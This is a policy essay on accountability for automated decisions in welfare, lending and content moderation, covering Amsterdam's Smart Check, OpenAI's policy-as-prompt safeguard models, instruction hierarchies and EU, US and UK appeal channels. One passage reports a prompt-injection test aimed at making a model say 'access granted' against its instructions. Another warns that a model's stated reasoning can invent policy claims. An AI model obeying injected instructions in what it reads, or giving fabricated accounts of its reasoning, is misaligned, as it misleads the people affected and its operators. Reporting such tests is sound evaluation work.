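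Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group and its members feared another scandal. But officials may be poor judges of what recipients would accept. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) summarizes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, in which benefit recipients were more skeptical of AI decisions than other people. Those who did not receive benefits overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when paid for accurate guesses. A right to appeal to a human raised trust only slightly.

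### An alderman's decision

The council's advice was not binding, and after receiving it the city went on to test the model and prepare the pilot. In Bovens's terms, the council's members had taken part in a decision but could not hold anyone to account for it. The elected city council could do so, but it learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, felt that officials were informing the city council rather than asking it to vote.

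That fall the region's audit office urged the mayor and aldermen to personally make decisions about the fairness of algorithms, and to discuss with the city council how certain they should be that a model was unbiased. The mayor and aldermen accepted the advice on October 10 in their formal reply, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), and promised that high-risk algorithms would need their approval. Until then, civil servants had made choices such as which measure of fairness to use.

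In early November de Zwart formally recommended ending the project. De Koning and others on the team wanted more time, perhaps 12 months, to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, sided with de Zwart in late November because nobody could be certain that the model did not discriminate. He later told the city council that other parties would rightly have criticized him for a pilot with an enormously biased algorithm. Accountability worked as it should here, because he expected to have to defend the model to people who could damage him politically. The city council questioned officials in two sessions in early 2024 and endorsed his decision on April 17.

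The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The true figure is uncertain because existing staff did much of the work. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more people to contact residents in person.

Indiana spent ten years in court after canceling its contract with IBM, but Amsterdam owned its system and could stop using it. The city also gave Lighthouse Reports the code and documents as soon as the reporters asked for them in January 2023. According to Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI*, privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests on those records and returned the totals. Lighthouse believes this had not happened before.

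City ownership does not guarantee such openness. Rotterdam also had its own welfare algorithm, and Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* found that nobody could trace the ethical choices behind it. Recipients called in for a review could not properly see what part the algorithm had played. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Even Amsterdam's public register entry for Smart Check, last updated in September 2025, omits the pilot's results. It marks the system as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than staff.

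### Back to the caseworkers

Ending Smart Check returned the screening to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision." Without the model, the city might never have measured the caseworkers' bias. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process and then postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center. Van der Vliet was not surprised by the bias, which she said recipients had always complained about.

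The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024. Under the rules for its successor (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), the mayor and aldermen appoint the members from candidates nominated by a committee, and they also choose half of that committee. Former members of the old council cannot join. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) studies six AI systems, including Smart Check, from countries as different as China and the United States, and uses the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability processes without meaningful enforcement. The comparison is strained, because Amsterdam opened its model to critics and then ended it. But the term fits the council's advice on whether to proceed, because the city was free to ignore it. Proposals for communities to write AI rules themselves are meant to remedy that weakness.

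Few cities did even this much. Bagchi asked the ten largest Dutch cities for their risk assessments of algorithms used for fraud detection and profiling, and could analyze documents from only four. Tilburg used some such algorithms but had no assessments. Eindhoven, which has a large technology industry, first said that the request was too extensive and that only one of its employees knew about the algorithms. A month later it said it didn't use any.

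## AI rules that a community can set for itself

The benefit recipients who opposed Amsterdam's Smart Check could object to the city, but they could not change how the system worked. A locally adjustable policy would have let them change part of it. The possible adjustments differ in cost and in how much control they leave to the company that built the system.

| Adjustment | Who can make it | Main cost | What the provider still fixes |
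|---|---|---|---|
| Move a threshold | Whoever controls the setting, usually the bank or agency that bought the software | Almost nothing to change, but one kind of mistake becomes more common | What the score predicts and which data it uses |
| Keep certain cases for a person | The organization that employs the staff | Salaries | The score or flag that picks out the cases |
| Write the policy a model reads | Anyone with access to the model's instructions | Drafting, testing and computing time | The model, and any instructions that outrank the local ones |
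| Supply examples | People who know the local standard | Minutes for a few examples, months for thousands | How the model learns from them |
| Retrain an open model | A group with engineers | Labeled examples, hardware and upkeep | The original training, though not later changes to the group's own copy |

Many systems already have some of these controls, but residents can rarely use them. Credit2B's clients could decide how closely to follow its recommendations, but the businesses asking for credit had no such choice.

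### Who chooses a loan cut-off, and who pays for it

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 loan applicants into three groups by risk of default. A repaid loan earns the lender 100, and a default costs the lender 900.

| Default risk | Applicants | Expected to repay | Expected to default | Lender's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 588 | 12 | Gains 48,000 |
| 8% | 300 | 276 | 24 | Gains 6,000 |
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 20 | Loses 10,000 |

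The lender breaks even when one borrower in ten defaults, because nine repaid loans earn 900 and the tenth loses 900. In the last group, 20 of the 100 borrowers would default, so a lender that wants the most profit will refuse them and earn 54,000. Lending to everyone earns 44,000, so serving the last group costs 10,000, or 125 for each of the 80 people who will repay. The other 20 get loans they cannot repay, and may end up with debts and a damaged credit record.

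The model's predictions are not enough to decide whether that is worth doing. A 10 percent cut-off is not neutral, because it is based only on the lender's gains and losses. Suppose a loan is worth 250 to each of the 80 borrowers who repay, and defaulting does 500 worth of harm to each of the 20 who don't. The borrowers' net gain is then 10,000, which equals the lender's loss. If a loan is worth more than 250 to those who repay, the community as a whole is better off when everyone can borrow.

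Who should set the cut-off depends partly on who pays. If the town set it and the lender bore the cost, the town would have little reason to refuse anyone, and the lender would have a reason to do business elsewhere. The other borrowers could cover the cost instead, with each of the 864 who repay paying about 12 more. Or the riskiest group could cover its own cost, but the lender would then need to earn 225 on each loan that group repays, and a price that high might push more of those borrowers into default.

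The fairest arrangement is probably for the town to choose the rule and pay at least part of its cost. The council could promise to cover 10,000 of the 18,000 that the lender expects to lose on the last group's defaults. It would have to put that sum in its budget, where voters could see it and object. It would also need someone to check the lender's estimates, because if the true default rate was 10 percent, the town would be paying for nothing. Money alone would not guarantee fair treatment. Even with a full federal guarantee on pandemic loans, conventional lenders turned away Black-owned firms more often.

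### Keeping some decisions for a person

A cut-off treats all 100 applicants in the riskiest group alike, but a loan officer might be able to tell them apart. If she can pick out 60 whose risk is only 5 percent, the other 40 have a risk of 42.5 percent. Of the group's 20 expected defaults, three are among the 60 and 17 among the 40. Lending to the 60 earns 5,700 and loses 2,700, so the lender makes 3,000 more than by refusing the whole group, and 57 sound borrowers get credit. The review pays for itself if it costs less than 30 per application. This gain comes from correcting errors, so it needs no subsidy. The other 23 sound borrowers would still be refused unless someone agrees to subsidize lending to the 40.

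Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI can give more frontline staff this kind of role. Normally, the more freedom a caseworker has, the harder it is for a supervisor to check her decisions, because she handles each case differently. They think AI can ease this trade-off by taking over routine work and gathering background on difficult cases, which leaves staff more room for judgment. Its records can also help managers notice decisions that look out of line. They call this accountable discretion.

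Goldsmith and Yang report examples from several countries. In two Swedish municipalities, software suggests decisions on routine benefit applications, and caseworkers decide when the data conflict or a client's situation is unusual. Staff in Mölndal could concentrate on their clients, and staff in Malmö had time for more follow-up meetings. Danish caseworkers can reject a program's prediction that someone will be unemployed for a long time. But in Switzerland, employability scores nudged caseworkers toward clients who were easier to help. In Pennsylvania, judges often disregarded scores for the risk of reoffending because they did not understand how the tool worked.

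The argument is conceptual, and nobody has measured whether AI increases both discretion and accountability overall. The computers in the Dutch grants office also started as support for its officers and later took over their decisions. Most of the added accountability is to superiors, and residents gain less. For example, commanders of Brazil's environmental police can now follow their officers on digital dashboards. Staff in Norwegian municipalities study anonymized chatbot conversations to find out where people get stuck, which may improve the service but does not oblige anyone to answer a particular resident.

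A community could decide which cases must go to a person. For example, a rule that someone must phone applicants before refusing them over a missing document would probably have helped many families in Indiana, though it would have required more staff.

### Writing the rule in plain language

Language models offer another kind of local control, because people can write a rule in ordinary words and have the model judge each case by it. Researchers call this policy-as-prompt, a prompt being the instructions given to a model. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download, modify and run.

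OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that judges a piece of text against a policy, both supplied by the operator. The model returns a verdict and its reasoning, and the operator decides what to do with them. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum might write a policy to catch posts about cheating, or a review site one to find fake reviews. The same method could sort letters to a welfare office, but OpenAI tested it on online content.

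Older moderation software learns from thousands of posts that people have labeled acceptable or unacceptable, not from the rule itself, so changing the rule means retraining the software. With a written policy, moderators can change a rule by editing a sentence, which takes hours instead of weeks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

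Labeled examples still have advantages. OpenAI found that software trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a model that reasons from a policy, especially on complex risks. Few communities could produce that many, since labeling 20,000 examples at one minute each would take more than 330 hours. Including a handful of examples in a written policy takes far less work and can clarify what the policy covers. In both cases, the examples reflect the judgment of whoever chose them. Amsterdam's model, for instance, could have learned the prejudices of the staff who labeled its cases.

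Hardware is a smaller obstacle. The 20b model runs on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed. A local charity or a small town could afford one. The models are slow and need a lot of computing power when they check everything on a large platform. In some product launches, OpenAI has used up to 16 percent of its computing power on this kind of checking. An office with a few hundred applications a month would need very little.

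### What the provider still decides

A community that writes a policy may not have the last word on it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes how instructions to a language model are ranked. The model developer's instructions come first, followed by those of companies that build products on the model, and then those of the people who use the products. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. A moderator's rule, however firm it looks, is one instruction among several and may conflict with the others.

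OpenAI sets out its own version of this order in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it revised on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the order essentially unchanged, along with the red lines, which are limits that no developer or user can lift. Users can override many of the other rules by asking, and the model sets aside the weakest ones if the context suggests that the user wants something else.

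Suppose a town's welfare office buys an assistant from a software company that built it on an OpenAI model. The town's rule about who counts as needy would rank below OpenAI's boundaries and probably below the software company's instructions, which the town might never see. OpenAI's boundaries would probably cause little trouble, because they leave open choices such as whether a widow should come before a married couple with the same income. The software company's instructions are a bigger worry, because one that told the assistant to keep approvals within a budget could override a generous local rule without the town noticing.

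OpenAI's boundaries can also protect residents from their own officials. In Mowshowitz's reading, the new version puts more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private information or breaking the law. A town could not properly instruct such a model to publish a rejected applicant's medical history, even if the idea were popular locally.

The provider also influences cases that a local rule does not cover. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that the company wants its models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a case. If a town's policy told the model to consider "recent hardship" without mentioning a failed harvest, the model would decide whether a failed harvest counts, using judgment that OpenAI trained into it. The revised Spec warns models against substituting their own judgment for a person's, but no one can correct an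 unclear rule until someone notices that it is unclear.

OpenAI can revise the Spec again without asking anyone who relies on it. The October revision moved a rule about controlling side effects from the level that only OpenAI can change to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted this, though the practical difference may be small. The Spec is also not a reliable guide to what a model will do. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI acknowledges its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec."

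A community that runs its own copy of an open model avoids some of this. OpenAI trained the safeguard models to prioritize system messages, which come from whoever runs the model, over instructions from developers and users. A town's instructions would therefore take priority on its own copy, and no company could update that copy without the town's consent. The town would still depend on OpenAI's choices during training, and OpenAI attaches a usage policy to the models in addition to the license.

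### How faithfully models follow a supplied rule

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the safeguard models contains the most relevant measurements. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted its judgment of a text as correct only if it applied every policy correctly.

| Model | Texts judged correctly under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool | 52.2% |
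| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the extra training | 32.1% |

The models might do better in ordinary use than these scores suggest. OpenAI did not report how many policies it used, but if there were five, a model that applied each one correctly 86 percent of the time would get all five right only 47 percent of the time, assuming its mistakes were independent. The version of the 120b model with extra training scored about 14 points higher than the other, but a small community could hardly repeat that training.

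The safeguard models did better on two older sets of test posts, with F1 scores between 79 and 83 percent. F1 combines the share of bad posts a model catches with the share of its flags that are right. For one of the two sets, OpenAI used only a short handwritten policy, about what a volunteer might write. A forum could tolerate that many mistakes because a moderator can restore a deleted post, but an office that made as many mistakes when refusing people food aid would do serious harm.

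These are indirect tests of local rules, because OpenAI adapted the policies from its own. A rule residents wrote in their own words might be harder for a model to apply, particularly if it relied on shared local knowledge. The scores are also more than a year old, and newer models probably do better.

People who stand to gain from a decision may try to persuade the model to ignore the rule. In one test, a user's message was written to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The larger safeguard model resisted 73 percent of the time and the smaller one 51 percent, both less often than the models they came from. The risk still applies to moderation models because the posts and applications they read can contain instructions, though OpenAI considers this weakness less important for models that do not chat with the public.

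Communities that use less common languages may get worse service. On a translated test of general knowledge, the smaller model answered 82 percent of questions correctly in Spanish, 64 percent in Swahili and 53 percent in Yoruba when it used the most reasoning. OpenAI points out that this test does not measure how well the model applies a policy in those languages, but a model that understands Yoruba poorly is unlikely to apply a rule written in Yoruba well.

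The model's written reasoning is useful for finding out why it misread a rule, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including claims about the policy that do not match its text. A resident who received it as an explanation could waste time arguing against a rule that does not exist.

A town could cheaply run its own test by having residents decide 100 past cases, with the names removed, and comparing their answers with the model's. Some disagreements would be errors, and others would show that the written rule did not express what residents wanted. If the model disagreed with them on ten cases, the true disagreement rate might be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent, so a test this small would catch a bad policy but could not confirm that a policy was good. In *Conversation Networks* (2025), Roy, Lessig and Tang similarly argue that people without technical expertise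 should help audit AI systems.

### Who gets to write the rules

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that communities should have more than a setting to adjust. Alignment is the process of training a model to behave as its developers intend, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. No group can represent everyone, so developers' choices about whom to ask affect every place that uses the model. OpenAI's researchers conceded early on that they could not align a system to everyone's preferences at once. Peter and Devlin propose that communities should shape models for particular uses, that models should accommodate conflicting values, and that the people affected should have real influence over the result.

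They warn that consultation often falls short of this. In one project, about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for Anthropic's models. Anthropic acknowledged that the public's version overlapped little with its own, and adopted only one of the principles people had voted for. Peter and Devlin found that other such projects also collected opinions without letting participants decide what the finished model would do. The Amsterdam council could also give opinions but not decide, even with a city government nearby.

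Their proposal fits some uses better than others. One of their examples, a tool that helps voters compare parties, can present several views and let each person weigh them. But a benefits office has to either pay a family or refuse to. Even if it records that residents disagreed, it still needs one rule, so some residents won't get the one they wanted.

Roy and colleagues describe a process that could help a community agree on its own AI rules. In vTaiwan, a public consultation program in Taiwan, people first meet to identify the issues, then respond to one another's statements on Polis, an online tool that finds points of agreement and division. Smaller groups draft recommendations from the results, and government officials turn these into policy. The final step matters most for accountability, because the officials can still rewrite or drop what the public proposed.

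Even a well-run process can hurt people who are outnumbered. In the loan example, the 900 applicants in the safer groups could outvote the 100 in the riskiest group over whether to pay 12 more each. Local standards can also be openly discriminatory, as the "suitable home" rules in American welfare offices were. If such a rule were written down, a court or a journalist could at least find it. But a rule that gave priority to long-standing residents could exclude recent immigrants without mentioning them. Local control therefore needs limits that a local majority cannot vote away, including laws against discrimination and some of the AI provider's rules.

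Small places will struggle to use these powers well. Goldsmith and Yang note that technical skill varies widely among public officials, and that AI may shift decisions toward managers and central offices if they are the only ones who know how to use it. Even Eindhoven said that only one employee knew about its algorithms, and a village is unlikely to have anyone who does. The nonprofit ROOST, which OpenAI, Google and other technology companies set up with $27 million, plans to share policy templates and test data so that small platforms do not have to start from nothing. Templates would save much work, but if 300 towns adopted the same one without reading it closely, they would again be governed by a rule written elsewhere.

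The software can also weaken the local knowledge that made a rule worth having. Neumann and colleagues argue that volunteer moderators learn what their community wants by applying its rules and discussing hard cases. If a model takes over that work, moderators lose practice and may start rewriting the rules to suit the model. Some may also keep their instructions secret so that people can't get around them, which leaves members not knowing which rule they broke. The researchers base this argument on earlier studies and did not observe these effects themselves.

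Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist with decisions, since a model cannot take responsibility for one. Roy and colleagues agree that people have to be responsible for the outcomes that AI helps to shape. In practice, a town would have to name an official who maintains the policy, can explain why it changed and can suspend it if it goes wrong. If the residents who wrote the policy are no longer involved and the software company only follows instructions, a family refused under it does not know whom to ask.

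## Complaints, appeals and reviews open to the people affected

Some laws let a family that a program turns down ask for the reasons, or for a person to review the decision, without having to find the people who wrote the program's rules. In Britain, residents can also request a review on behalf of a whole town.

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can ask for | Who can change the outcome | Time and cost |
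|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | People about whom a program alone made a significant decision | The logic behind it, a human review and a chance to contest it | The organization responsible, or a court | Reply within one month, or three if complex; free |
| EU AI Act | People harmed by a decision that relied on certain high-risk AI | An explanation | Nobody, under this right alone | No set deadline |
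| EU Digital Services Act | Users of online platforms | An independent opinion on the platform's decision | The platform | Normally within 90 days; free or nearly free |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Consumers whom an automated tool helped to turn down | Correction of wrong data and, in some cases, a human review | Whoever made the decision | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| UK cash access rules | Residents and local groups | A review of a place's cash services | The body that runs the reviews | Banks pay for new services |

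### Credit scores in the European Court of Justice

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must normally be able to have a human step in, give her side and contest the result. The law protects people, not companies, so a firm like China's Company A could not use it.

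In Germany, a lender turned down a woman whom the court papers call OQ after a credit agency, SCHUFA, gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders made the decisions. If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed her an explanation, because the lender had not calculated the score and did not know how SCHUFA had.

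The Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. At least for credit scores, the ruling addresses what Bovens called the problem of many hands by making the credit agency answer for its own part.

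A second case settled what the agency has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, another credit agency. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) on the legal blog Recent Developments in European Consumer Law. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

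American lenders have to explain less, because they can list a factor in a refusal notice without explaining how it counted. The hypothetical Indonesian family in Demak is outside the GDPR's reach, but its case shows why the difference matters. The formula put the family's spending at about 334,000 rupiah a person, above the cut-off of 320,000. If officials told the family that it would have qualified, at 304,000, without a private toilet, it could check whether they had recorded the toilet correctly. But the family would also have qualified, at about 286,000, if it cooked with firewood. Both explanations are true, so someone has to choose which to send, and a family that hears only about the toilet may never discover that its stove was recorded incorrectly.

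Neither customer got a quick answer. OQ complained to the data protection regulator in October 2018, and the regulator rejected her complaint in June 2020. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, but a German court still had to decide her case. The Austrian customer already had a final judgment against Dun & Bradstreet and went to a second court to have it enforced. The GDPR does not require lenders to publish how often a human review changes a refusal, so an ordinary applicant's chances are hard to estimate.

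The word "solely" also limits the right. The prohibition probably does not cover a lender that gives a loan officer real freedom to depart from the score, and a busy employee's nominal check may be hard to tell from a real one.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting this part of the GDPR. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the article would no longer have been a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the compromise text member states discussed in spring 2026 did not include the change.

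### Whether the AI Act's right to an explanation has started

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains a broader right to an explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit or their eligibility for public benefits. Unlike the GDPR's prohibition, it applies even when a person made the final decision. That could matter for a system like Amsterdam's Smart Check, where several employees were involved between the score and the outcome. The organization using the AI must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for businesses, points out that the company that built the system does not have to answer the person affected. Article 86 also does not give anyone a right to a new decision.

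The right to an explanation, in Article 86 of the AI Act, was due to begin on August 2, 2026. A week before, an amendment took effect that moved the duties for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the first three sections of Chapter III and left other provisions on their existing timetable. On a literal reading, this did not delay the right to an explanation, because Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amending regulation, which the Council of the EU (2026) published, gives the "imminent general application" of the rest of the Act as the reason for its urgency.

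Applicants probably already have the right to an explanation but will struggle to use it for another year. A bank could argue that the right has no practical effect yet, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. That argument seems weak, since Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses. The bank could more plausibly say that it doesn't know enough to explain a decision, because it needs instructions that the system's builder doesn't have to supply until December 2027. Several countries had also not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise these systems.

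### Social media users and the outside dispute bodies

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has produced much better evidence on appeals. Users can complain to a platform that restricted their post or account, or that left up a post they reported. The platform must not leave the complaint to software alone, as a written question in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) notes. Users can also go to one of nine certified outside bodies. The platform covers the cost and must engage with the body in good faith, but it does not have to accept the ruling.

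Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, is based in Dublin and received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, and decisions took 65 days on average.

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Disputes in which the Centre saw the content | Platform's decision reversed, where it saw the content |
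|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account restored | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| A removed post restored | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Someone else's post taken down | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the cases it could examine. People who dispute a decision probably have better grounds than most, so this figure does not mean that platforms get most decisions wrong.

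The Centre made 72 percent of its decisions without seeing the content. Its staff can open a live post through its link, but only the platform has a copy of a post it has deleted. If the platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the Centre can find for the user by default. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Thousands of users therefore won without the Centre assessing whether Meta had been right, and the Centre says many wrote to it in frustration.

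A Berlin body, User Rights, reports an even higher reversal rate of 84.4 percent. Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026) explain in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that default rulings account for much of it. When User Rights reviewed the legal substance of a case, it ruled against the platform 72.1 percent of the time. Two of the researchers work for User Rights, but their figures on what happened after the rulings reflect poorly on the system. TikTok acted in line with the body's recommendation in nearly 90 percent of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13 percent. Fewer than 7 in 100 complainants against Meta got what they wanted, compared with 69 in 100 against TikTok.

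The difference between TikTok and Meta suggests that the outcome depends more on the company's willingness to cooperate than on the merits of the complaint. Indiana's welfare hearings were slow, but applicants who won were entitled to the benefit.

### Colorado's twice-changed law

In May 2024 Colorado passed one of the first broad American AI laws, modeled loosely on the EU's approach to high-risk systems. In 2025 legislators delayed its start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, and then Elon Musk's company x.AI challenged it in federal court. Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce it while lawmakers prepared a replacement, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026).

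Governor Jared Polis signed that replacement on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless x.AI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision with serious consequences for a consumer, so a company cannot escape it just by having an employee approve the result. It covers insurance and public benefits, including decisions on renewing them (DLA Piper, 2026). Indiana's system did much of its damage through renewal decisions.

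Someone who receives an unfavorable decision can correct wrong personal information and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. Consumers cannot refuse automated treatment in advance, except under California's rules, which let them opt out unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer.

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law, so a resident whose bank ignores a request for human review cannot sue under it. Many of the industries and organizations likely to use these tools are also exempt, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that would have preferred a stronger law. The attorney general's office must also write detailed rules before January, and nobody can know how often reviews will succeed until some have taken place.

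### Why so few people appeal

Only a tiny share of dissatisfied social media users seem to reach an outside body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) cites the European Commission's count of 165 million moderation decisions that users contested with the platforms. The platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, and outside bodies reviewed a little over 1,800 cases in the same period. The 1,800 figure looks incomplete, because the Dublin body alone made more than 10,200 decisions in a year. But even 50,000 outside disputes would be about one for every 2,300 complaints that the platforms rejected. Some of the users whose complaints were rejected presumably accepted the answer.

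Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, argues that people use the outside bodies once they know about them. He runs Appeals Centre Europe, which received 23 disputes on its first day in November 2024. On May 28, 2026, the day its latest report came out, individuals sent it 128. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Awareness can explain only part of that growth, because the Centre also began accepting disputes about Instagram and about suspended accounts during that time, and the latter soon became its largest category.

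Platforms could make these dispute bodies easier to find. The law requires platforms to tell users about this option, but in July 2025 the bodies jointly asked TikTok to make its notices clearer. TikTok said it expected to make changes by the end of the year, but did not answer a reminder in December. Many people who do find a dispute body bring it the wrong sort of case. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, and about half of those rejections were because the law did not cover the dispute.

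Help from a local organization seems to make a difference. The Slovak association digiQ sent the Centre in Dublin posts, mostly in Slovak, that attacked Roma, migrants and other groups. The platforms' filters had missed the posts or nobody had assessed them, and the Centre sided with digiQ in 84 percent of the disputes it could examine. A group in Belgium did the same for hate speech among Balkan communities. Slovakia and Belgium are among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person, but the groups' own submissions raise those totals, and nobody has compared similar people with and without such help.

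Better explanations should help too, as Indiana's vague refusal notices showed. Clear reasons may also discourage some appeals. Eder and colleagues suggest that a well-argued ruling against a user can spare him a lawsuit he would lose, a benefit that a count of appeals would miss.

More appeals would do little good, though, where the company ignores the result. The Dublin body issued over 1,000 rulings in cases from digiQ and two similar groups, but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

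### What an appeal leaves in place

In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the model's nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre in Dublin found for the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. The Centre judges only whether a platform has followed its own policies and leaves the value judgments behind them to the platform, so a photographer who had left the nipples visible and argued that the rule was prudish would have had no case.

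When officials review a program's output, they usually check results one at a time, after the system's design has settled how to weigh fairness against cost. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls this the "oversight fallacy." He distinguishes administrative failures, such as badly calibrated software, from political ones, where nobody with authority openly made the trade-off. He wants elected officials to set limits before a system goes into use, and to make vendors prove they meet those limits before winning a contract.

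A single case can sometimes change a rule for everyone. OQ's lawsuit affects every credit agency in the EU whose scores largely determine lending, and the class action in Indiana changed what the state had to put in its notices. These rulings changed procedures, but the judges did not decide which borrowers deserve credit or which families are needy.

People also need to know that something went wrong before they can appeal. The gap that Howell and colleagues measured would have caused about 39 of every 1,000 Black-owned firms that sought pandemic loans from conventional lenders to miss out. No owner could have told from her own refusal that her firm was one of the 39, because the pattern appeared only when researchers compared many applications. Similarly, readers who saw the Sacramento Bee's flawed sentence before the paper removed it had no reason to ask for a correction.

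Governments can make the problem worse by keeping the right to appeal while dropping the duty to tell people that AI has affected them. In the United States, a 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to notify people affected by AI and to offer an appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the appeal but dropped the notice, according to Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. They also interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and analyzed 49 policy documents from 19 states. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document states that it creates no enforceable right. A resident who was not notified therefore cannot base a complaint on it, even if she later learns that AI affected her.

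### A review for a whole town

In the United Kingdom, residents, community organizations and other interested parties can request a review if they think their area has too few places to get or deposit cash, as Parallel Parliament's *LINK Scheme Holdings* explains. No one needs to have suffered an individual wrong. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, has set rules to protect local access to cash since September 2024, and LINK, the nonprofit that runs the main cash machine network, carries out the reviews. LINK's *Cash Access Assessment Process* (2026) adds that the person asking must know something about the community, and that anyone can ask LINK to look at its decision again.

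LINK also reviews a place automatically when a bank announces it will close a branch. A town therefore gets a review even if nobody there knows the scheme exists, unlike with an individual appeal. LINK (2026) reports that it has assessed more than 2,200 closures since 2022.

It considers travel times, how many older or vulnerable people live nearby, and how many local shops depend on cash. The general standard is that 95 percent of people should have free access to cash within one mile in towns and cities, or three miles in the countryside. LINK sometimes describes the aim as letting people get cash where they buy their milk.

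The most ambitious result is a banking hub, a shared branch where customers of any bank can pay in and withdraw cash. Staff from different banks work there on different days. Clay Cross, in Derbyshire, got one six years after its last bank closed. Of the first 100 hubs that LINK recommended, 38 followed a community's request, according to Finextra's *LINK recommends 100th UK location to receive a Banking Hub*. Five more later followed community requests, including hubs for Helston in Cornwall and Market Rasen in Lincolnshire, according to LINK's *Five new Banking Hubs confirmed following community requests*.

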